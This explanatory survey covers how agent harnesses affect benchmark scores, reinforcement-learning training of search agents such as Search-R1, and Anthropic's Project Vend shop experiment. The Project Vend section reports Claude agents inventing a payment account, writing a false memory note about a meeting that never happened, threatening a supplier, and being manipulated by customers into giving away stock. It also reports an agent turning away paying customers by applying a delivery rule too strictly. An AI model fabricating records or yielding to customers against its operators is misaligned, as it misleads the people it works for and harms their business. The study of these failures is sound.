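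The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) was an attempt to remove some of these differences by running everything through the same software. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues report 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. On a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, they compared SWE-agent with a general-purpose harness. SWE-agent did better in 11 of 12 comparisons. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that in these comparisons Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% with SWE-agent to 34% with the general-purpose harness, and GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%.

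These are among the largest harness effects on record, but they rest on little evidence. Most of the scores on HAL's results page, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, come from a single run. One entry combines two runs of Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 54% and 68%. The gaps for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 are too large to be only this kind of variation between runs, but a fault could have caused part of them. OpenAI's o3 scored 46% in one harness and 0% in the other, which suggests that something in the second setup did not work. Liu and Han cite a similar case from another study, in which a harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

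One of HAL's other gaps did turn out to be an error. On its airline customer-service benchmark, the general harness trailed a specialised one by 13 points. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026), a separate audit, found that the benchmark graded a conversation only after it had formally ended. Agents in the general harness often sent a closing message and stopped without triggering that ending, so the grader scored only 51% of their conversations and HAL recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the ungraded conversations by the same rule, the overall gap disappeared. HAL's maintainers confirmed the error and added a warning to the page. Liu did not regrade the software tasks, so the gaps there may still be real.

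### What a controlled experiment needs

Suppose model $m$ works in harness $h$, and $r$ numbers the repeated runs. The score can be written as

$$s_{mhr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mhr},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is what the model adds in any harness, and $\beta_h$ is what the harness adds for any model. The term $\gamma_{mh}$ covers how well this particular model and harness suit each other, and $\varepsilon_{mhr}$ is the luck of one run.

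The data cannot separate $\alpha$ from $\beta$ if strong models appear mostly in elaborate harnesses, or $\gamma$ from $\varepsilon$ if each model-harness pair runs only once. An experiment therefore needs to run every model in every harness and repeat at least some of the runs. HAL's data grew to 54 models and 13 harnesses, but according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) they were "neither fully crossed nor evenly replicated".

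METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) is a smaller but more careful comparison of those two harnesses with METR's own. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a basic ReAct loop. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a harness in which model instances give advice, propose several actions and rate them before one action runs.

To measure the uncertainty, METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat the ReAct loop in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed its result.

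The products may have been at a disadvantage because their developers built them to be used with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, such as saving the changes, to a user who wasn't there. METR's result therefore applies to unattended work, and a programmer who checks in regularly might see a larger difference.

### Running the same agent again

Liu and Han ran the most complete controlled study. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated some of the runs without changing anything. They divided the usable SWE-bench Verified tasks into the 45 that take people the longest and a larger set of 447, of which they could score 445. Where the table gives several numbers, each comes from a separate run.

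| Model and tasks | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B, larger set | 78.2% | 79.3% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, larger set | 82.7% and 84.0% | 82.7% and 80.9% | 82.9% and 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, larger set (only 391 tasks) | 95.1% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, hardest 45 | 24 and 23 solved | 21 and 20 solved | 27 and 27 solved |
| Claude Opus 5.5, hardest 45 | 36, 37 and 36 solved | 37 solved | 38 solved |

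No harness was consistently best. Averaged over the four models that ran on the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Their scores were this close even though Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

Individual tasks show the same pattern. On the hardest 45, rerunning the same agent changed a median of 13% of outcomes, and so did switching the harness. Switching the model changed 26%. Many of these changes cancel out, so the total scores move less.

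The study also found exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. The likely reason is that OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue when a response reached the maximum length, whereas Claude Code did. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at that limit, and 33 of them failed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks.

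These exceptions are the $\gamma$ in the formula, and they make it hard to give each part a fixed share of the credit. On the larger set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash beats Qwen3.8-27B by 2.5 points in mini-SWE-agent, using the average of its two runs, and by 13.5 points in OpenCode. Each figure holds only for its harness, so neither is the true difference between the models.

Liu and Han also removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, and Claude Opus 5 still scored within one task of its usual result on the 45 hardest tasks. In 2024, removing the edit command from SWE-agent had lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by 7.7 points. The two experiments used different tasks, and only a large difference would be detectable on 45 tasks. But the results suggest that current models can edit files well enough from the command line and no longer need the help that made SWE-agent successful.

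The harness still greatly affected cost for some models. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per attempt in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. A short prompt did not guarantee low costs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent because it took 141 steps there, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and each step resent the growing history.

Results are mixed for other kinds of work. On long AI research tasks, *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that changing the harness moved a model's best score by at most 0.035 and did not change the ranking of three models. In a test of scientific work, *SciWorkBench* (2026) found that whether Claude Code or Codex was better depended on the model. The effects were much larger on GAIA, a set of questions that combine web search with reasoning, where a comparison cited in *Mingbird* (2026) found differences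 of up to 28 points for the same model.

### Searching for a better harness automatically

If a harness is just code, an agent can try to improve it. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, treat this as a search for

$$H^* = \arg\max_{H}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\tau}\,[\,r(\tau, x)\,],$$

the harness $H$ with the highest expected score $r$, where $x$ is a task and $\tau$ is the trajectory that the fixed model produces on it.

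Their system starts from existing harnesses and stores the code, scores and full trajectories of every version in files. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, looks through these files for the causes of failures and writes new versions. The system tests them, saves the results and repeats the process. A typical search tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

The agent needed the trajectories to find out why a harness did badly, because a score shows only that it did. In an experiment on classifying texts, the median harness scored 50.0% when the agent could read everything, 34.6% when the agent saw only earlier code and scores, and 34.9% when it also had summaries of what had happened.

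The search started from two harnesses, Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 76.4%, from 62.9% in Terminus 2 and 74.7% in Terminus-KIRA. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 37.6%, compared with 28.3% and 33.7%, respectively.

These gains are probably overstated, because Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks. Picking the best of many versions favours those that were lucky on these tasks, and the lead over Terminus-KIRA with Opus 4.6 amounts to fewer than eight of 445 attempts. They checked the code for task-specific answers, and they argue that the benchmark is too small to split. However, *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) did split it, using 36 tasks to improve Terminus 2 and keeping the other 53 for the final test.

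The other experiments in *Meta-Harness* provide better evidence because they used separate test questions. On text classification, the best harness found by the search scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best one designed by people. On difficult mathematics problems, a harness that looked up similar solved problems raised the average score of five models by 4.7 points. A standard keyword search provided most of that gain, and the new harness scored only 1.3 points higher than the keyword search.

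### Does the gap shrink as models improve?

In software repair, the gap between harnesses mostly shrinks as models improve. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared published SWE-bench Verified results for two generations of Claude. OpenHands led mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with Claude Sonnet 4. They then ran ten models on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, another test of issue repair. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with Qwen3.7-Max. The pattern was less regular for the DeepSeek models. OpenCode hardly helped the weakest of them, helped the middle ones more, and gave the strongest only 0.6 points, or two tasks.

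The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a whole program after trying out the original. Only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode. On the full set of 200 programs, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9% in mini-SWE-agent, 51.7% in OpenCode and 52.3% in Claude Code.

To find out where this gain came from, Hu and colleagues added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. File tools raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 4.6 points, and sub-agents designed for this kind of task raised it by 5.9. Shortening the history lowered it by 4.9 points, probably because the agent lost requirements it needed later. A short history had helped in SWE-agent, so the best design depends on the task and the model.

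With all the parts together, the score rose to 50.3%, close to the commercial-scale harnesses. Judging by its trajectories, the model seems to have explored more sensibly. When it used mini-SWE-agent to rebuild the program jq, it ran the original 133 times and passed only 25% of the tests. With the added parts, it needed 43 trials and passed 68%. For the calendar program calcurse, it stopped after three trials in mini-SWE-agent but made 45 with the added parts.

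Terminal-Bench results show little sign that the gap between harnesses shrinks as models get stronger. With the human-written harnesses that Lee and colleagues list, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores between 13.9% and 35.5%, and the much stronger Opus 4.6 scores between 58.0% and 81.8%. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the 81.8% from the published code, but the Opus scores still span 17.3 points without it. Opus 4.6 scores lowest with Claude Code, its own developer's harness.

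The type of task may explain part of the contrast with SWE-bench. Repairing a bug usually means changing a few functions by following fairly standard steps, and Hu and colleagues suggest that developers have trained their models on such tasks. Terminal tasks vary more, so the model benefits more from a harness that handles long-running commands well or checks the work before stopping. The evidence from the two benchmarks also differs in quality. The small gaps on SWE-bench come partly from controlled experiments, while most of the large gaps on Terminal-Bench come from teams that tuned their harnesses to a public leaderboard. A study like Liu and Han's, with several strong models and repeated runs on Terminal-Bench, would show how much of the gap remains.

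SWE-bench Verified also leaves little room now for a harness to make a difference. In Liu and Han's runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, without internet access, solved about 93% of the 492 usable tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the highest score that Guo and colleagues mention in their June 2026 survey is 82.2%, achieved by GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI.

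## Search-R1 and deep research: training the model to run the loop itself

ReAct, Auto-GPT and SWE-agent mostly left the model's weights unchanged and relied on the instructions, examples and commands around the model. WebGPT was an early exception. Since then, developers have increasingly trained the weights on the loop itself. The model practises searching, reading and searching again, and training reinforces the behaviour that tends to lead to a correct result.

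### Learning from the final answer

The main method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, and the attempts differ because it draws its tokens at random. A program scores each finished trajectory. Training then adjusts the weights so that the choices in high-scoring trajectories become more probable and those in low-scoring ones less probable. Each task needs only a question and its answer, whereas for WebGPT people wrote out good trajectories.

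In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters this way and released the code. The prompt is one paragraph with no worked example of a search. It instructs the model to reason whenever it gets new information, and to put each search query and the final answer between special markers. When the model finishes a query, the harness pauses generation, retrieves three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, inserts them and resumes generation. A run ends when the model gives an answer or has taken four actions.

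One test question was "Curious is a women's fragrance by a singer born in what city and state?" A model trained in the same way but without search decided that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston". Search-R1 made three searches:

1. "Curious fragrance information" returned an article that named Britney Spears.
2. "Britney Spears birthplace" returned McComb, Mississippi.
3. "McComb, Mississippi location" returned an article about the town, and the model then gave the right answer.

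The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise, so "McComb" alone would earn nothing. Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as the model verifying its answer. But that search may just have been wasted, since the second had already found the city and the state, and the reward doesn't penalise extra searches.

A single score at the end can still teach a model when to search. Suppose it attempts the fragrance question five times and succeeds twice. The average reward is 0.4, so every choice in the successful runs gets credit of $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$ and those in the failed runs get $0 - 0.4 = -0.4$. The useless third search gets credit too, but over thousands of questions, good queries turn up more often in successful runs than in failed ones, so their net credit is positive. If all five attempts succeed or all five fail, every credit is zero and the model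 learns nothing from that question.

GRPO, one of the two algorithms Jin and colleagues tried, works essentially this way. For their main results they used the other algorithm, PPO, in which a second network estimates the expected reward.

### The masked objective

If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $q$ for the question and $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ for the tokens of a trajectory, retrieved passages included, PPO training maximises

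$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_t I(y_t)}\sum_t I(y_t)\,\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\right],$$

$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})}.$$

- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training questions and over trajectories from the model as it was before the update, $p_{\text{old}}$.
- $I(y_t)$ is the mask. It is 1 for a token the model wrote and 0 for a retrieved token. Dividing by its sum gives an average over the model's own tokens.
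- $A_t$ is the advantage, the credit in the example above. In PPO it measures how much better the run turned out than the second network expected at that point.
- $\rho_t$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one.
- The clip, with $\epsilon = 0.2$, removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than about 20% in one round.

Suppose "Britney" had a probability of 0.20 in the second query and an advantage of 0.6. Raising the probability to 0.22 gives $\rho_t = 1.1$ and a term of 0.66. The term reaches its maximum of 0.72 at a probability of 0.24, and raising the probability further doesn't increase it. A separate penalty, weighted by 0.001, keeps the trained model close to the original.

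Without the mask, the training would treat the words of the retrieved article about Curious as if the model had chosen them. A successful run would make the model more likely to write about "golden Anjou pear" itself, and a failed run would make it less likely, but neither change would improve its searches. The mask applies only to the training objective, so the model still reads the passages before it chooses its next token. Masking raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 34.3% to 43.1%, and the 3-billion model's from 26.2% to 30.3%.

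*SSRL* (2025) complicates this explanation. Its model wrote the "search results" itself from memory, yet masking them still helped. Perhaps masking also helps by concentrating the learning on the queries and the answer.

The mask also marks the boundary between agent and environment, token by token. But if the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the harness adds "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." The definition of $I$ doesn't cover this sentence, because the model didn't write it and it wasn't retrieved.

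### Results against retrieval without training

The table shows the average percentage of exact matches across seven question sets. The reinforcement learning runs started from base models, while the untrained methods used versions tuned to follow instructions.

| Method | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 13.4 | 18.1 | 22.7 |
| One retrieval, no training | 27.0 | 30.4 | 28.1 |
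| Prompted search loop, no training | 25.5 | 20.6 | 31.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, no search | 22.9 | 27.6 | 35.7 |
| Search-R1 | 30.3 | 43.1 | 47.9 |

For the two smaller models, a prompted loop was worse than a single retrieval. The loop became worthwhile only after the model was trained to use it. During training, the 7-billion-parameter model's outputs first got shorter as it dropped filler, then longer as it searched more often.

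The smallest model learned much less. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that each require several facts, it scored 8.8%, about the same as a single retrieval (8.0%) and far below the prompted loop (32.0%). It may have learned little more than to search once. All the models searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia, which is much easier than searching the web.

A reward can instead score the tool call itself. In *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning*, Paprunia, Kharidia and Doshi (2025) gave credit for valid JSON, the right tool and the right arguments, but none if the model added other text. Qwen2.5-3B's share of correct calls rose from 6.1% to 71.1%. This method needs the correct call for every training question. For a long search, a single correct call is rarely available because many different queries could lead to the answer.

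### Deep research and BrowseComp

In February 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web for several minutes and writes a report. *Introducing deep research* attributes the feature's abilities to end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks. According to the *deep research* system card, this training taught the model to search, click, scroll, interpret files and run Python code. Some training tasks had reference answers, as in Search-R1. For open-ended tasks, another model graded the response against a rubric. This makes it possible to train on reports, but the grader's mistakes can make the reward wrong.

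In April 2025 OpenAI released BrowseComp, a test with 1,266 questions whose short answers are easy to check but hard to find. One search is rarely enough to answer them. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a version with a fixed collection of documents, shows that the difficulty is mostly in finding the right documents. GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% of its questions correctly with a keyword search tool and 93.5% when it was given those documents.

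GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored close to zero on BrowseComp without web access, according to *BrowseMaster* (2025). BrowseMaster, a harness with two cooperating agents, raised DeepSeek-R1's score to just over 30% without retraining the model. Deep research reached 51.5%, but *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) notes that deep research scored only about 10% when it was given little computation per question. These scores don't show how much of the difference came from training, because the systems also used different models and searched for different lengths of time.

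*UNIBROWSE* (2026) allows a cleaner comparison of the gains from tools and from training, on five tests that combine browsing with images. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 38.6% without tools and 63.2% with them. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much smaller model, averaged 43.9% with tools, 50.6% after training on example trajectories, and then 54.4% after reinforcement learning. Tools added 24.6 points and training added 10.5, though in different models.

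Long searches help most when each step depends on the one before. In *MedBrowseComp* (2025), OpenAI's o3 answered 19 of 50 medical questions correctly with ordinary search, and its deep research version answered 25.5. On questions that required four or five steps, deep research systems were more than twice as accurate as ordinary search.

BrowseComp scores have since risen above 90%. Steel.dev, a site that collects published results, lists GPT-6 Astra at 91.5%, and LLMReference's *BrowseComp* lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 92.1%. Each company chooses its own tools, budget and way of handling old context, so a difference of a point or two between scores means little.

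### Kimi K2 Thinking: 300 steps

Moonshot AI released an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025 with weights that anyone can download. According to its model card, it was trained end to end to interleave reasoning with tool use. It could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help, and it scored 60.2% on BrowseComp, compared with a human baseline of 29.2%.

The footnotes to Kimi's announcement show how much the harness still did. It stopped each search after 300 steps and limited the reasoning at each step to 24,000 tokens. When the history outgrew the 256,000-token context window, it hid all earlier tool outputs. On another test, Humanity's Last Exam, it blocked the website Hugging Face, where the model might have found leaked answers. Without the block, the score rose from 44.9% to 51.3%.

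Even after training on long chains of calls, the model often got the format of its requests wrong in the simple harness of Zhang and colleagues. Long chains are also slow, because each call must wait for the previous one to finish. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) addresses this with a system in which several agents work in parallel. The system scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, compared with 74.9% for a single agent.

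### What moved into the weights

| Function | ReAct (2022) | Search-R1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When to search or retry | Model, guided by worked examples | Model, trained on final answers | Model, trained on tool use |
| When to stop | Model, or harness after 7 turns | Model, or harness after 4 actions | Model, or harness after 300 steps |
| Running the search | Harness | Harness | Harness |
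| Fitting results into the context | Tool returns five sentences | Harness cuts results at 500 tokens | Harness hides old outputs |

The picture of a general reasoning core in a loop fits ReAct well, because PaLM was not specially prepared for the loop. It fits the trained models less well, because they learned habits for searching, retrying and finishing in a particular harness with its own formats and limits, and those habits are now in their weights. Execution, storage and permissions remain outside the model. Moonshot AI could perhaps have trained its model to avoid Hugging Face, but only a block outside the model could have guaranteed it.

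### Do trained models depend on their harness?

If training teaches habits for one harness, the model may do worse in another. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested this on SWE-bench Verified. The trained models in the table were trained on recorded trajectories. Those for SWE-Lego and Nebius came from OpenHands, and those for Nex-N1 came from several formats. The first three models in the table started from Qwen3-32B, and Nebius started from Qwen3-30B.

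| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

Both models trained in OpenHands scored lower in every other harness. But 15 of the 16 scores of trained models are higher than the untrained model's score in the same harness, so most of the trained models had learned something about repairing software that carried over to other harnesses. The exception is SWE-Lego in OpenCode, because OpenCode could not read the format of SWE-Lego's tool calls. *Orchard* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a model called Scale-SWE produced invalid output in every harness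 but its own.

Thangarajah and colleagues attribute much of the gap to mismatched planning habits. When they asked two of the models to write a plan first, scores rose by only about two points. Plans from stronger models helped more, but those plans can contain much of the solution, so this is weak evidence that planning habits explain the gap.

Training a model in several harnesses makes it less dependent on any one of them. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), training in the harness ZeroClaw alone raised a model's score in ZeroClaw from 32.5% to 46.0%, but its score in Codex only from 12.2% to 16.8%. Training in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex together raised the ZeroClaw score to 48.5% and the Codex score to 32.5%.

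Codex was one of the training harnesses in that second run, so the result is little evidence of how the model would do in unfamiliar ones. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested unfamiliar harnesses. They made three versions of each of five harness parts, such as the system prompt and the tool interface, which gives $3^5 = 243$ combinations. They trained on 18 of these, chosen so that every pairing of versions from two different parts occurred exactly twice. In Claude Code, which was not used in training, a model with 4 billion parameters averaged 24.5% before training, 28.6% after GRPO in one harness and 37.2% after GRPO in all 18. With PPO, the advantage of varied harnesses was only 2.5 points. *Harness-S* (2026), which also trains with several related harnesses, reports gains that carried over to Claude Code and OpenClaw,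 though scores there stayed below those in the original harness.

These are all fairly small open models. The strongest models seem to depend less on the harness, since Claude Opus 5.5 did about equally well in all three of Liu and Han's. Its developer may have trained it in many harnesses, or it may be good enough to adapt.

### Will harnesses keep shrinking?

In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led deep research at OpenAI, argued for training and said they expected the most powerful agents to rely on reinforcement learning for the task itself. On this view, a programmer who writes rules for when to search again is guessing at what the model could learn from thousands of attempts.

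BrowseComp results lend some support to this. According to Steel.dev, Qwen3.5-397B scored 69.0% when the harness used a simple method to condense its history and 78.6% when the harness discarded old context. Five months later, Kimi K3 scored 91.2% with summaries of its history and 90.4% with no context management, thanks to its million-token window. The larger window had replaced most of what context management contributed.

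Other parts of the harness still help. *HarnessCompass* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to develop a harness automatically, then gave it to Claude Sonnet 4.6. On tasks not used in development, Claude scored 73.6% with this harness and 70.2% with one that offered only the command line. *AutoSaddler* (2026) tuned a harness with Claude Opus 4.6, and the result also raised the weaker Haiku 4.5's score by 5.6 points. However, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found no gain on unseen Terminal-Bench tasks, where the average score stayed at 63.2%. Some automatic improvements are evidently solutions to particular tasks, and training could absorb them or a new set of tasks could make them useless.

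Guo and colleagues expect training to change what the harness does without eliminating it. That seems right, and which parts training can replace will probably depend on what they do. Worked examples, reminders to plan and special editing commands make up for decisions the model handles badly, so better training can replace them. But results also depend on the quality of the search engine. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, a small OpenAI model made about 1.9 searches per question with either of two search tools, but answered 4.1% of questions correctly with keyword search and 13.4% with a tool that matched passages by meaning. Training could have taught the model to write better queries or search more often, but the better search tool would still have to come from outside the model.

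## Project Vend: a model given a shop, tools and a goal

Many objectives are looser than finding a singer's birthplace, which has one right answer, or repairing a program, which then either passes its tests or fails them. In spring 2025 Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. Its partner was Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI agents by letting them run businesses. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop lost money.

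### The parts of the shop

| Part | In the shop |
| --- | --- |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7, with no special training for business |
| Objective | Make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers; the shop goes bankrupt if its balance falls below zero |
| Tools | Web search, email, price changes at the checkout, and messages to customers on the chat service Slack |
| Notes | Balances, expected cash flow and other facts, because the shop's full history would not fit in the context window |
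| People | Anthropic employees as customers, and Andon employees who restocked the shop for an hourly fee |
| Premises | A small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment |

Andon's staff also played the wholesalers, though nobody told the agent this. Its email tool could not send real emails. Anthropic nicknamed the agent Claudius.

### The first month

Claudius did parts of the job well. It quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products when an employee asked for a brand of chocolate milk, and it refused to order sensitive items. Its main errors concerned money:

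- *Selling below cost.* One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others followed. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The steepest fall in the shop's net worth came when it bought a large batch to sell for less than it had paid.
- *Ignoring a good offer.* A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.
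- *Inventing payment details.* For a time it told customers to send money to a Venmo account that it had made up.
- *Giving discounts.* It handed out discount codes to people who pressed for them and gave some goods away. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off until one of them pointed out that they were 99% of its customers. Claudius then announced an end to discount codes, but brought them back within days.

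Claudius's strangest error began on 31 March, when it described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, a person who did not exist. When a real Andon employee objected, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract with Andon in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional address of the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

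Claudius then wrote in its notes that it had met the security staff, who told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place. After giving customers this explanation, Claudius returned to normal. The false note may have helped to end the confusion, though false notes in an agent's memory usually do lasting damage. Anthropic doesn't know what started the confusion.

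### The second phase

Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a much better business. By the end of the phase, the shop rarely had a loss-making week, and Claudius had a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. The table lists the main changes.

| Change | Type | Apparent effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5 | Model | Not measured separately |
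| Purchase cost shown for every item in stock | Tool | Made accidental sales at a loss less likely |
| Web browser, customer database, payment links, reminders | Tools | Better research, and payment before Claudius placed an order |
| Prompt to check price and delivery time before quoting | Procedure | Higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic ones |
| "Seymour Cash", an agent acting as chief executive | Extra agent | About 80% fewer discounts, but three times as many refunds |
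| "Clothius", an agent for custom merchandise | Extra agent | Many profitable products, and less work for Claudius |

Anthropic counts the required checks among the most effective changes. Seymour Cash, the agent acting as chief executive, was less useful. It denied more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers, but approved about eight times as many as it denied. It also doubled the number of store credits. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Both ran on the same underlying model, so Seymour Cash shared many of the blind spots it was supposed to correct. Anthropic suggests that the shop may have made money despite Seymour Cash's management.

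Determined customers could still ruin the business. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters run their own test, the reporters talked the agent into giving away all its stock and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### Larger businesses in 2026

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson doubts humans could run the office machine much better and says agents do best in simple businesses. In a test with about 25 Fortune journalists, an agent lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything the night before the deadline.

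Andon has since opened a shop in San Francisco, run by an agent called Luna, and a café in Stockholm, run by one called Mona. Both have human staff. In September a visitor to the shop found no customers and heavy losses, according to the report that Slashdot summarises. The café usually has fewer than ten purchases a day, and on many days Mona's use of the language model costs at least as much as the café takes in, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

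In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three models each started five real online businesses, and all fifteen lost money. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a browser and email, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
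| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. It turned away paying customers because it applied a 24-hour delivery rule too strictly. Claude Fable 5.2 made almost all the sales but spent more on advertising than it earned. New businesses often pay for advertising before they have many customers, so 77 hours is too short to tell whether any of these businesses would have become profitable. The losses exclude the cost of running the models.

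### What a single shop can show

Project Vend showed that a capable model can invent a payment account and send real customers to it, but one shop is too little evidence to establish how often such errors occur or what prevents them. Anthropic and Andon kept changing the setup throughout the second phase, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the newer models and how much from the tools. Anthropic's employees also grew tired of pressing for discounts, which would have raised profits even if the agent had stayed the same.

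Andon's other machines had similar problems, so Claudius's weakness was not limited to one shop or one model. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines, six language models and more than $14,000 in sales. The agents often put pleasing customers ahead of profit, and none had made a meaningful profit even though Andon's staff regularly intervened. However, the machines were all in the offices of AI and related companies, where people tried to trick the agents almost every day. The agents would probably have lost less money with ordinary customers.

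A simulation allows a fairer comparison of models. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each model runs the same simulated vending business for a year, five times over. GPT-6 Astra led, finishing with an average of $15,515, while Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182. Because every model runs the same business, such a gap is much more likely to be due to the models themselves. But the simulation contains only the problems its designers thought of. A later version of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, sold nothing in the five real businesses it ran.

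### Profit, discounts and the meaning of the objective

Many definitions of an agent mention a goal set by a user. In the shop, it isn't obvious who the user is. Andon and Anthropic set the goal, but customers, who wanted low prices, sent most of the messages. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree. That training suits a chatbot, where the person typing is usually the person the model should help, but a shopkeeper has to be polite to customers while working for someone else.

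An instruction to make a profit doesn't rule out discounts. Suppose a drink costs the shop $2 and sells for $3. A 25% discount lowers the price to $2.25 and the profit from $1 to $0.25, so the shop has to sell four times as many to earn the same amount. That might work for a new product, but it's unlikely to work for everything in an office where nearly every customer qualifies for the discount. A single discount is therefore weak evidence that the agent has abandoned its goal, while repeated discounts without any such calculation are much stronger evidence.

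Customers could also add goals of their own. At one of Andon's other machines, a customer got the agent to begin every message with scores for trust and business, and Andon Labs reports that it then seemed to prioritize the scores over profit. During a "Happy Hour" it sold $50 of store credit for $1. When one customer asked for a thousand of these deals, the agent agreed to provide $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of that credit. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1.

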